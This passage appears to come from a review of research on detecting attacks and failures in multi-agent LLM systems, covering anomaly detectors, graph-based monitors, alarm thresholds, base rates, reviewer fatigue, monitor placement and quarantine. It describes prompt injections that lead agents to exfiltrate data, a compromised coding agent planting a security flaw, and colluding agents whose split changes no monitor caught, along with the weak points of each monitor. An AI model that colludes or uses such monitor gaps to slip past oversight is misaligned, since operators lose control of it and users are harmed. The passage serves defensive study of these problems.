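Solomon and colleagues tested seven applications built on two popular agent platforms. Two were trip planners, and the others wrote Instagram posts, worked with a real-estate database, generated fiction, or were designed only to provoke hallucinations or biased answers. The main results come from five of the applications, whose agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The table compares the combined detector with a GPT-4o judge that read each agent's input and output.

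| Problem | Combined detector: recall | Combined detector: false positives | GPT-4o judge: recall | GPT-4o judge: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Direct prompt injection | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| Poisoned database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

The first two rows show failures that arise without an attacker, and the other three show deliberate attacks. Direct injection puts the hostile text in the user's input, and indirect injection puts it in something the agent retrieves. The combined detector had an average recall of 77% and an average false-positive rate of 27% across all the scenarios, with three variants of direct injection counted separately. Averaged the same way, recall and the false-positive rate were 65% and 22% for the failures, and 82% and 29%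 for the attacks.

The averages hide how much detection varied between attacks. The indirect injection lured an agent into following one deceptive link after another, which filled the log with extra activity. LogBERT, an older detector that uses only the sequence of logged events, caught 97% of these runs with 5% false positives. A poisoned database changes what an agent reads but may leave the rest of its work much the same. In that test, the combined detector flagged clean runs slightly more often than poisoned ones. Detection seems to depend on how much a problem disrupts the agents' routine, whether or not someone caused it on purpose. An injection that made the travel group book one wrong flight might leave almost the same record as booking the right one, so the 94% in the table is weak evidence about such a case.

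An anomaly score doesn't distinguish failures from attacks either. The explanation layer is meant to do that, using two language models. The first reads the log of a flagged run and either labels the type of problem or calls the run benign. The second traces the problem to the agent that introduced it. The benign option removed about 60% of the false alarms on average, although a wrong "benign" verdict would also dismiss a correct alarm. The first model often mislabelled attacks as hallucinations, presumably because manipulated and mistaken agents both drift from their task. Like Gemma's categories, these labels are a poor basis for choosing a remedy.

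The combined detector's clearest advantage is speed. It took 0.057 seconds on average to reach a decision, while the fastest approach based on a language model took 8.4 seconds. These times cover only the scoring, not the wait for agents to produce activity to log.

LumiMAS is trained on normal runs, but Solomon and colleagues chose each threshold on a validation set in which half the runs had failed. An operator without examples of failure would have to set the thresholds some other way and might get worse results. Some changes to an application, such as replacing a tool, require retraining, which takes little more than an hour on an ordinary processor. Retraining also requires new runs known to be clean, because the detector will learn the behaviour of any compromised agent in them as normal.

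### Turning messages into a graph

Features such as speed and length describe one agent at a time. An interaction graph adds the connections between agents. Each agent is a point, called a node, and each message is a link between two nodes. For the travel group, the monitor creates nodes for the planner, the research agent and the vendor. When the planner asks the research agent for prices, the monitor draws a link from the planner to the research agent and attaches the message's time and text. Tools can be nodes too, so a query from the vendor to its booking database becomes another link.

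He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, draw two graphs. (Their system is separate from Gosmar and Dahl's, despite the name.) A static graph, drawn up before the system runs, contains every connection that its configuration allows. A dynamic graph records the connections that the agents actually make. The monitor then checks the dynamic graph at three levels:

- A node check asks whether an agent or tool behaves as its role requires. It would flag the research agent for calling a payment tool.
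- An edge check examines a single link, for instance a message that raises the planner's budget without the traveller's approval. ("Edge" is the usual term for a link in a graph.)
- A path check follows a chain of links. Text might travel from a hotel's web page to the research agent, then to the planner, and end in a nonrefundable payment by the vendor. Each step could be ordinary when the chain is not.

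SentinelAgent combines these checks with semantic inspection. Existing safety models examine the nodes and edges for jailbreaks, invented tool calls and prompt injection. The monitor also compares each path with a library of known attack paths. If a path looks suspicious but none of its nodes or edges has raised an alarm, the monitor checks them again with a lower threshold. If it still finds nothing, a person reviews the path.

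Builders of such a system have to decide which paths to put in the library. He, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that treating every unexpected path as an attack would cause too many false alarms. They have a language model propose likely attack paths from each agent's permissions, and security experts correct the list. The path check is therefore unlikely to recognise a path that neither the model nor the experts foresaw, though the other two checks might still catch something along it.

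The evidence for SentinelAgent is two case studies. In the first, an email assistant has one agent that sorts incoming mail, one that summarises it and one that replies. An attacker's email tricks the system into sending a false reply in the user's name or giving away details from the user's calendar. Both the false reply and an ordinary automatic reply follow a route from the incoming email to the sorting agent, then to the replying agent and out through the email tool. The graph shows where to look, but the monitor still has to read the messages to tell the two apart. It caught both attacks partly by finding instructions in the email that broke the rules for replies.

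The second case study uses Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose group of agents. A harmless-looking request for a summary contained hidden instructions, which the agent that runs code followed, sending data to an outsider. SentinelAgent traced the chain from the request to the code.

These cases show that the method can work on attacks its designers had in mind. They don't give a detection rate, and without a large set of harmless runs there is no false-positive rate to compare with that of LumiMAS or of Gosmar and Dahl's check.

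### Finding the agent that doesn't fit

A model can also learn to find unusual agents in a graph without a library of paths. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns each agent's response into a vector. A small neural network then combines this vector with a weighted average of the connected agents' vectors and the average for the whole group. The resulting description, *z*, reflects what the agent wrote and how it compares with its neighbours and with everyone else.

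The agent's anomaly score is its average similarity to the group, with the sign reversed:

score(*i*) = −(1/*N*) × Σⱼ sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)

Here *N* is the number of agents and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In an invented example, three of four agents have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The average includes each agent's similarity to itself, which is 1. The first three score −(1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = −0.75. The fourth scores −(1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = −0.40, the highest in the group, and the system cuts that agent's links to the others.

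BlindGuard trains only on normal traffic. Miao and colleagues create artificial attacks by pushing some normal response vectors in random directions, by an amount proportional to each vector's length. The network then learns to place the unaltered agents close together and the altered ones far away. But a careful real attacker tries to sound like the rest of the group, so its messages may fall much closer to normal traffic than the artificial attacks do. Miao and colleagues recognise that artificial and real attacks differ, which is why they train the network to compare agents instead of teaching it a fixed boundary.

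Miao and colleagues developed BlindGuard in response to *G-Safeguard* (2025), a graph detector that learns from agents labelled as malicious or normal. They object that real attacks are too rare and too well hidden to supply enough labels, and that a detector trained on one kind of attack may miss another. *G-Safeguard* was tested against attacks through prompts, tools and memory, on agents connected in chains, trees, stars and random patterns. It also worked on larger groups without retraining, which helps an operator who adds agents over time but doesn't show that it would catch new types of attack. Miao and colleagues report that BlindGuard generalises better than detectors trained on labels, in tests with three types of attack and four communication patterns. This is plausible, since a detector trained without examples of attacks can't overfit to one kind, but so far the evidence comes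 only from their own experiments.

Both approaches analyse a group at one moment. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) adds time by giving each agent a separate node in each round of discussion. A link runs from an agent in one round to every agent that reads its answer in the next, so the graph records how an error spreads. Like LumiMAS, GUARDIAN uses an autoencoder, which here reconstructs both the answers and the links. GUARDIAN scores each agent by its reconstruction error and removes the agent with the highest score before the next round.

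In one of GUARDIAN's test cases, four agents had to work out how many of 35 marbles were red. A compromised agent answered 5.95, another agent mistakenly insisted on 6, and the other two answered 8. GUARDIAN removed the compromised agent after the first round and the mistaken one after the second, and the remaining two agreed on 8, the correct answer. The method treated the attack and the honest mistake the same way, which does no harm if the only aim is a correct answer.

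Zhou and colleagues report an average detection rate above 80% for hallucinations and injected errors. Between 8% and 31% of the agents removed were actually correct, depending on the task and the type of problem. Because this is a share of removed agents, it corresponds to a precision of 69% to 92% and isn't comparable with the false-positive rates above. Wrong removals were most common when an attacker altered messages in transit, perhaps because the agent that looks unusual in that case isn't the one at fault.

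The group's final answers improved, though the detector may account for only a small part of the improvement. With one compromised agent in a group running on GPT-4o, the group using GUARDIAN answered 81.5% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a plain debate between agents and 80.1% for DyLAN, which organises the agents differently and has no dedicated defence. On mathematics problems the figures were 72.1%, 45.2% and 70.3%. GUARDIAN's advantage over DyLAN was larger with the older GPT-3.5, at 8.6 percentage points on the mathematics problems.

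On mathematics problems with GPT-3.5 agents that sometimes hallucinated, accuracy with GUARDIAN fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, but stayed higher than with the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tested. They trained a separate model for each set of questions and tested it on questions from the same set, so the results don't show how GUARDIAN would do on an unfamiliar task.

All of the agents in these tests had the same role and answered the same question, which suits a method that looks for the odd one out. In the travel group, the planner, the research agent and the vendor write different things because they do different jobs. A detector trained on normal traffic can learn to expect those differences, but the majority can still be wrong. If the vendor and the planner both repeat that a museum is open on Mondays, and only the research agent has checked that it is closed,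 the research agent looks anomalous.

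## Combining detectors and choosing when to raise an alarm

Text patterns, behavioural checks and language models miss different attacks and raise different false alarms. An operator who runs all three needs a rule for turning their verdicts into one decision. Gosmar and Dahl compared four such rules on their 1,000 test messages, half of them attacks:

- **Any one flags.** The monitor raises an alarm if at least one detector does. It catches everything that any detector catches, but it also passes on every false alarm.
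- **All must agree.** In this test, both the text patterns and the language model had to flag the message.
- **Majority vote.** At least two of the three detectors must flag it.
- **Cascade.** Two of the four text patterns can raise an alarm on their own, and the language model decides about every other message.

The cascade uses the patterns for credential files and for switching off safety features, which were chosen from their wording before any results were counted. It leaves out the other two patterns, which match many ordinary sentences.

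| Rule | Gemma 4 12B: attacks caught | Gemma 4 12B: false alarms | Qwen3 8B: attacks caught | Qwen3 8B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 419 | 57 | 217 | 11 |
| Any one flags | 419 | 84 | 276 | 58 |
| All must agree | 130 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Majority vote | 158 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Cascade | 419 | 57 | 232 | 23 |

With Gemma as the language model, no combination of detectors beat the model alone. The other detectors found no attack that Gemma had missed, so raising an alarm when any one detector flagged only increased false alarms from 57 to 84. Requiring detectors to agree removed most of the false alarms but also more than two thirds of the detections, because the patterns matched none of the medium or hard attacks.

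Qwen misses more attacks, so the other detectors could catch some that it missed. The "any one flags" rule raised recall from Qwen's 0.434 to 0.552, catching 59 more attacks but also raising 47 more false alarms.

Combining detectors helps most when they miss different things. In Gosmar and Dahl's longer conversations, the patterns and the behavioural check each missed some of the 50 hostile ones, but together they caught all 50. The behavioural check raised 25 false alarms, and adding the patterns raised no more.

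The cascade gave exactly the same results as Gemma alone, but its two patterns do match some harmless messages. They added 12 false alarms with Qwen, and they added none with Gemma only because Gemma flagged those messages too. The cascade's benefit was speed, since 89 of the 1,000 messages no longer needed a call to the language model.

### Setting the threshold on separate data

Qwen's low recall came largely from thresholds that didn't suit it. To find better ones, Gosmar and Dahl divided each of a message's five risk scores by that risk's threshold and kept the largest result. Suppose Qwen gives a message 0.49 for prompt injection, where the threshold is 0.70, and 0.20 for data exfiltration, where it is 0.50. The ratios are 0.70 and 0.40, so the message's combined score is 0.70. This message raises an alarm at a cut-off of 0.60 but not at a cut-off of 1, which is equivalent to the original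 thresholds.

The pair then split the conversations into two halves, chose the cut-off with the best F1 on one half, and measured its performance on the other. Using the same messages for both steps would have overstated the cut-off's performance, because it would have fitted quirks of those messages. Keeping each conversation in one half also stopped closely related messages from appearing in both.

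| Model and cut-off | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 (original) | 0.850 | 0.098 | 0.876 |
| Gemma, 0.43 | 0.895 | 0.139 | 0.885 |
| Qwen, 1 (original) | 0.397 | 0.016 | 0.562 |
| Qwen, 0.60 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.798 |

Qwen caught 78 more of the 267 attacks in the second half and raised only 6 more false alarms. The gap in F1 between the two models shrank from 0.31 to 0.09.

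Comparing models at one shared threshold can therefore be very misleading. Suppose two monitors rank all messages in the same order, but the second gives scores half as high. An attack that scores 0.90 on the first scores 0.45 on the second, so at a shared threshold of 0.70 only the first monitor catches it. With a threshold of 0.35, the second would make the same decisions as the first. It is fairer to choose a false-positive rate the operator can tolerate and compare how many attacks each model catches at that rate. Gemma was still the better model in this test, but by much less than the shared thresholds suggested.

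A calibrated threshold may not suit new traffic either. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained simple detectors on records of agents in four fields, such as banking and email, and tested them on a fifth field with unfamiliar tools. One detector had false-positive rates of 12% to 32% on familiar fields, depending on the field. At the same threshold, the rates rose to 50–72% when the field was new. Adjusting the threshold on 200 unlabelled records from the new field lowered them only to 22–31%.

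### When attacks are rare

Half of the messages in Gosmar and Dahl's test were attacks, whereas in a working system almost all messages should be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that the travel agents exchange 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are hostile. A monitor with Gemma's recall of 0.838 catches about 84 of the 100. At Gemma's false-positive rate of 0.114, it also flags about 114,000 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so about one alarm in 1,360 is real.

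If π is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 84 | 114,000 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 84 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 84 | 1,000 | 7.7% |
| 0.008% | 84 | 84 | 50% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor can flag only about one harmless message in 12,000. Better recall hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every attack would add only 16 real alarms. The table also holds recall constant, which is optimistic, since a threshold high enough to remove that many false alarms would normally miss more attacks.

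Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

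Rates this low are also hard to verify. The second half of Gosmar and Dahl's data has 244 harmless messages, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.4%. An operator would need to see no false alarms in roughly 36,000 harmless messages to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.008%.

The calculated F1 is a poor guide for choosing a threshold in such conditions. Gemma's new threshold caught 12 more attacks and raised 10 more false alarms, which is reasonable when half of the messages are attacks. In the million-message example, the same change would catch four or five more attacks and add about 41,000 false alarms.

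Other researchers use base rates much higher than 1 in 10,000, but these come from different settings. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of what people ask language models, and describes this as only a proxy for how often the models themselves misbehave. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, 8.1% of the test cases are rogue. On that benchmark, a language-model judge with a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6% had a precision of about 60%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same judge's precision would be 0.17%. An operator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of its own base rate to tell whether a monitor is usable.

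Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it raised 12 false alarms for every real one. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of hard ones. At that attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard. The figure of 114,000 probably overstates the false alarms on everyday traffic, because Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made their harmless messages awkward. The true number could still be very large, since Gemma also flagged 8% of the harmless messages that matched none of the text patterns.

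A larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a monitoring prompt released by Meta, on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, it flagged 88% of the hijacked runs and 4% of the harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, that would give a precision of 32%. On a synthetic benchmark, it flagged 31% of the harmless runs, and the precision would fall to 5%.

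### What human reviewers can handle

At one minute per alarm, 114,000 alarms would take 1,900 hours to review. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the 1,000 false alarms would still take two working days. Security teams already face loads like this. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites an estimate that a typical company's security centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), cites one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

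Reviewers also become less careful when most alarms are false. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more recent experiment with Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user to approve each command. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, each was shown a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only 13.6% rejected it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts.

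Anthropic used this result to justify a change to its own product. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. But real users approve 97% of the prompts they see, which also suggests that many users don't read them closely. If reviewers of the travel agents' alarms did no better than the testers, they would recognise about 11 of the 84 real alarms.

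A monitor can keep the number of alerts manageable. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of records in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. That is about seven alerts a day, and no more than one for every 10,000 records. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but it is harder to know what the monitor missed, because employees may have overlooked the same cases.

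### Grouping alarms by conversation

An operator can cut the number of reviews by grouping all the alarms from one conversation into a single item. In Gosmar and Dahl's longer conversations, grouping the behavioural check's alarms would leave a reviewer with 65 items instead of 244, and 25 false alarms instead of 150.

Grouping worked well because the false alarms were concentrated in the 25 conversations with legitimate repeated questions, about six in each. Grouping would help little if each false alarm came from a different conversation. The reviewer also has to read more for each alarm, and the check still flags legitimate repeated questions.

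A false-positive rate measured on single messages needs recalculating for whole conversations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm as the probability that a safe sequence triggers at least one alarm. If false alarms are independent and each message has probability *F* of causing one, the probability of at least one over *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Over ten messages, a rate of 0.1% per message becomes about 1%, and a rate of 11.4% becomes about 70%. A threshold that produces few false alarms per message may therefore produce far too many per conversation.

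Operators can also wait for several alarms before involving a person. Anthropic's automatic check in Claude Code blocks each action it flags as dangerous and lets the agent look for another way, but it calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A single false alarm therefore causes little disruption, but waiting is riskier when a monitor can't block actions.

### Adding a second monitor

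A second monitor can check the messages the first one flags, so that a reviewer sees only messages that both flagged. In Gosmar and Dahl's cascade, by contrast, either a pattern match or the language model can raise an alarm alone.

*Agentic Security* (2026) calculates the effect of running two monitors in sequence for automated security testing. If the monitors make independent errors, their recalls multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. A first stage with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, followed by a second with 0.85 and 0.1, has a combined recall of 0.765 and a combined false-positive rate of 0.03. When 5% of items should be flagged, adding the second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%.

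The gain shrinks if the second monitor repeats the first one's mistakes, and disappears if it repeats all of them. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends using a different model provider, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule for the second stage, rather than a second prompt to the same model, which it considers a single detector with extra delay.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* suggests that last claim is too strong. The automatic check it describes has two stages, which use the same model and nearly the same prompt. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, while the second reasons step by step about whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions, the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17%. The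 sample is small, but some increase in misses is expected because the second stage can only dismiss alarms.

Even this improvement wouldn't be enough at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. With a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a million messages would produce 83 real alarms and about 4,000 false ones.

The main reason to use two stages is often to reduce cost. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing cost of another set of safety filters from 23% to about 1% by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what looked risky. But the cheap check can discard attacks before they reach the better monitor. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this with web requests. For one type of attack absent from the training data, a good model that screened everything escalated 99% of the requests. That fell to 79% when a cheaper model first chose which fifth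 of the traffic to pass on, and to 19% with an even simpler first stage.

### Asking the same monitor again

Running the same monitor twice does not provide an independent check. Gosmar and Dahl ran Gemma twice on all 1,000 messages and got identical scores and verdicts for every message, so the second run missed the same 81 attacks and raised the same 57 false alarms. They had set the model to choose its most likely output each time, which removes most of the randomness. They ran Qwen only once.

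Other monitors' verdicts vary somewhat when the same call is repeated. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 calls to AlignmentCheck with each of two models, 97% of the verdicts stayed the same. The 3% that changed could matter, because if chance variation caused a false alarm on even one harmless message in a thousand, the false-alarm rate would be about twelve times the 0.008% limit.

Running a monitor several times and taking the majority verdict can smooth out such variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language models that compare the quality of answers, found that 11 trials were enough, on average, for the majority verdict to match the verdict from 50 trials with 95% probability. But the 50-trial verdict is only the same model's most frequent answer, so more trials won't correct a model that is consistently wrong.

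*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model judges with edited text. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the style and reverse it when a small edit changes what matters. The more stable judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict, but only 0.319 for changing it when they should.

Operators could test a monitor the same way, using pairs of messages such as "Send the passport number to the airline the traveller chose" and "Send the passport number to the airline the vendor chose". These differ by one word, but the traveller approved only the first. A monitor that gives both the same score every time is stable but still misses the leak.

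## Where the monitor sits and what it can block

A monitor that recognises an attack can prevent the harm only if the message is still waiting for delivery, or if something can stop the agents before they act on it. Both depend on where the operator puts the monitor. Gosmar and Dahl describe four placements and compare their delays in words rather than measurements:

| Placement | What the monitor sees | Can it stop a message before delivery? | Delay |
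|---|---|---|---|
| Beside one agent | Everything that agent sends and receives | Yes, for that agent | Low, but it adds up for an agent that writes constantly |
| Gateway | Every message entering or leaving the shared space | Yes | Falls on every message |
| Passive listener | A copy of every message | No | None for the agents |
| Mixed | Depends on the parts | Yes, wherever one part sits in the message's path | Moderate |

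A monitor that runs on the same machine as the agent it checks is often called a sidecar. In the travel group, a sidecar for the planner could remove the traveller's passport number from a request for quotes before it leaves the machine. But that sidecar has only the planner's side of the conversation. The operator needs a sidecar for every agent, and the vendor's company would have to agree to run one too.

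A gateway gives the operator one place to apply rules and keep logs. It can also become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the operator must choose between stopping all messages and letting them through unchecked. It can't check anything that bypasses it, such as edits the agents make directly to a spreadsheet.

A passive listener has the same broad view and can fail without interrupting the agents. In EdgeCitadel, a system for running agents on several machines, the listener that stores all traffic can crash or fall behind while the agents carry on (*Poster*, 2026). But monitoring can stop without anyone noticing. Gosmar and Dahl acknowledge that nothing watches the monitors in their prototype, which is a passive listener. They suggest that monitors report their status as other agents do, so that a stalled one is visible.

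The operator also has to decide when during a task to check an agent. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) puts the check just before the agent's final reply, because checking every tool call would slow the agent down. This can keep an unsafe answer from the user, but it is too late to stop a payment the agent made along the way. Gosmar and Dahl's mixed design would instead block critical threats immediately and leave less serious ones to a passive listener.

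### Guards inside agents and checks between them

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a mixed arrangement works. It puts guards inside any agent whose software allows it, and these inspect user requests, tool calls and tool results. It also checks the messages between agents, which is the only protection available for an agent like the vendor's, whose internals belong to another company.

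Two kinds of checks run between agents. Ordinary code enforces permitted routes, message formats and capabilities, so it could reject any message the research agent sends directly to a payment service. A language model compares each message with a written description of the agent's role, which might forbid the vendor from asking when the traveller leaves home.

A check can lead to one of four responses: allow the message, give the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, ask the user to confirm, or block the message. If checks disagree, the strictest response applies. False alarms are less disruptive when they lead to feedback or a confirmation request instead of a block, but Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code suggests that many users would approve a dangerous action when asked.

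With agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra, 27.1% of attacks succeeded without protection, 7.8% with guards inside the agents and 4.8% with both layers. Performance on harmless tasks stayed within the statistical margin of the unprotected agents. These figures suggest that the inner guards do nearly all the work, but more than half of the attacks came from two benchmarks with only one agent, where there are no messages between agents to check. Separating the two groups, and weighting each benchmark by its number of attacks, gives a different picture:

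| Protection | Attacks that succeeded: single-agent benchmarks | Attacks that succeeded: multi-agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 14% |
| Guards inside agents only | 5% | 11% |
| Checks between agents only | 36% | 5% |
| Both | 5% | 5% |

For multi-agent systems, the checks between agents accounted for almost all of the improvement. Most of that came from the language model, since the fixed rules alone lowered the overall success rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. In one example, a task to prepare a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The inner guard allowed the request and it broke no fixed rule, but the language model blocked it because it exceeded the agent's role.

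An operator might not do as well at first. A coding agent wrote the role descriptions after reading each benchmark's documentation and some sample cases, so they may have suited those attacks unusually well. Kachuee and colleagues also warn that checking an outside agent's messages can't undo anything the agent has already done internally.

### How long a check takes

On Gosmar and Dahl's laptop, 95% of the text-pattern checks finished within 0.035 milliseconds, and 95% of the behavioural checks finished within 0.060 milliseconds. Gemma 4 12B took an average of 9.5 seconds per message, and Qwen3 8B took 5.6 seconds.

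Nearly all of that time went into writing the answer. Each answer was about 130 tokens long. Gemma produced roughly 14 tokens a second and Qwen 23, so an answer took about 9.3 seconds with Gemma and 5.7 with Qwen. Passing a message through an extra step takes much less time. Gosmar and Dahl cite a measurement of about 7 milliseconds per handoff in a similar system.

Other hardware will therefore give different figures. The laptop handled one message at a time, while a server with faster chips would produce each answer sooner and could process several messages at once. Shorter answers would also save time. A larger model, or one that reasons before it answers, could be slower, and a model hosted elsewhere adds network delay.

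The design of a check affects its speed as much as the hardware does. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed safety checks for robots over whole tasks rather than single messages. Checks that used only rules took almost no time, a single call to a small fine-tuned model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, and designs with several model steps took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

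Checks based on fixed policies are fast enough to apply to every action. A control layer in *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) typically added 12.4 milliseconds in a simulation, and a gate in *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which can hold or cancel an action, added about 0.05 milliseconds.

Even a moderate delay adds up when agents wait for each other. If the travel group exchanged 20 messages in sequence through a gateway running Gemma on that laptop, the job would take about three minutes longer. A passive listener wouldn't slow the agents, but it could fall behind them. Gemma takes 9.5 seconds per message, or about 380 messages an hour, so it would need nearly a minute and a half to read nine messages that the vendor had posted within ten seconds. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that a local model at these speeds is suitable for passive listening but not for blocking interactive traffic.

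### Acting on an alarm

A monitor that only listens needs another component to act on its alerts. In Gosmar and Dahl's design, this is the coordinator, which sets the rules and thresholds, distributes them to the monitors and decides how to respond to their alerts. It can quarantine an agent or revoke its access.

When the vendor in Gosmar and Dahl's prototype tells the other agents to ignore their instructions, the monitor alerts the coordinator, posts the alert in the shared space and sends it to any live dashboards. The coordinator quarantines the vendor and announces the decision in the shared space. From then on, the coordinator's relay and the demonstration agents drop the vendor's messages. An agent that neither uses the relay nor checks the quarantine list could keep posting. Gosmar and Dahl haven't measured how long after detection the decision takes to reach every component.

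Quarantine also does nothing about messages that other agents have already read. The planner may have acted on the vendor's instruction or passed it on. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by comparing ways of responding to an alert about a faulty output. In the main comparisons, the researchers supplied correct alerts, so the results show what a coordinator could achieve with perfect detection.

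Cancelling the flagged agent with A2A's built-in controls prevented all further harm in 12 of 42 runs. In the other runs, the harm came from agents that had already read the faulty output. Cancelling every agent worked in all 42 runs but saved none of the healthy work at risk. In a separate set of 54 runs, cutting the flagged agent's outgoing links, as G-Safeguard does, worked in 12.

Airlock records which agent has read which output. When an alert arrives, Airlock uses this record to trace everything the faulty item has affected. It can then pause all the affected agents, or let them continue and block only the actions that could do harm. Both methods prevented further harm in all 42 runs. Pausing typically preserved 83% of the healthy work at risk, and selective blocking preserved all of it.

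In one test, agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar that contained one false booking. Pausing and selective blocking both stopped the wrong lamp commands. Selective blocking also let the assistant answer five of a user's six questions correctly, whereas pausing left all six unanswered.

Speed also matters here. In another smart-home test, 13 lamp commands based on a faulty schedule could still be prevented when the alert arrived, with the first due 7.6 seconds later. If the alert had come 9.5 seconds later, about the time Gemma needs for one message, at least one of those commands would have gone through. Stopping an agent also takes time, and at the busiest site about 1% of control commands took longer than 2.3 seconds.

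The delay can become much longer as the system grows. When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents across 63 sites simulated on two computers, records of the agents' activity reached the coordinator 52 to 91 seconds late. Only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm after the alert. Airlock also needs every relevant message and action to pass through the operator's software, which is unlikely when some agents belong to other companies.

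### Blocking a compromised agent and a colluding pair

Hagag and colleagues built ORBIT to run different attacks and defences on the same groups of agents. Its monitor checks each action before it takes effect and can block it.

In Hagag and colleagues' multi-issue coding test, several GPT-5.4 agents fixed different bugs in one shared code repository. In one version, a compromised agent was also told to plant a security flaw. In the other, two colluding agents each made a change that looked like ordinary work, and the flaw appeared only when both changes were in place. The researchers ran each combination of attack and defence 50 times.

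The monitor runs on GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model than the agents use. It receives one message or tool call at a time, with no history, and assigns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the system removes the message from the conversation, or blocks the tool call and notifies the agent. The guardian uses the same model and threshold but also reads everything the agent has produced so far. It keeps a separate history for each agent, so it never reads the two colluders' records together.

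Hagag and colleagues also tested two defences that don't block actions. One adds a security warning to each agent's prompt. In the other, a second model with no tools summarises any untrusted content before the agent reads it.

| Defence | Compromised agent succeeded | Colluding pair succeeded | Bugs fixed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
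| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Summaries by a second model | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

The monitor and the guardian were equally good at stopping the compromised agent, so reading the agent's history made no visible difference. No defence measurably reduced collusion. Hagag and colleagues think this is because each colluder's actions are harmless when judged separately. The logs support this explanation. The monitor intervened repeatedly against the compromised agent but found almost nothing to block in the collusion runs.

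The monitor also did well in tests where the requests themselves were harmful, cutting successful misuse of browser agents from 36% to 10% and malware writing from 11% to zero. The warning in the prompt did just as well in both tests but had no measurable effect on the compromised coding agent. An operator who chose a defence on the browser results alone could be poorly protected against a compromised agent.

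The monitor blocked at least one legitimate action in 14 of the 50 harmless tasks (28%). The agents recovered by trying another approach, and the number of bugs they fixed didn't change measurably. Recovery is fairly easy in coding because an agent can make the edit again, but an agent booking travel may lose the last cheap seat before it can retry.

Raising the threshold reduced the false blocks but let more attacks through:

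| Monitor's threshold | Compromised agent succeeded | False blocks in 50 harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 |

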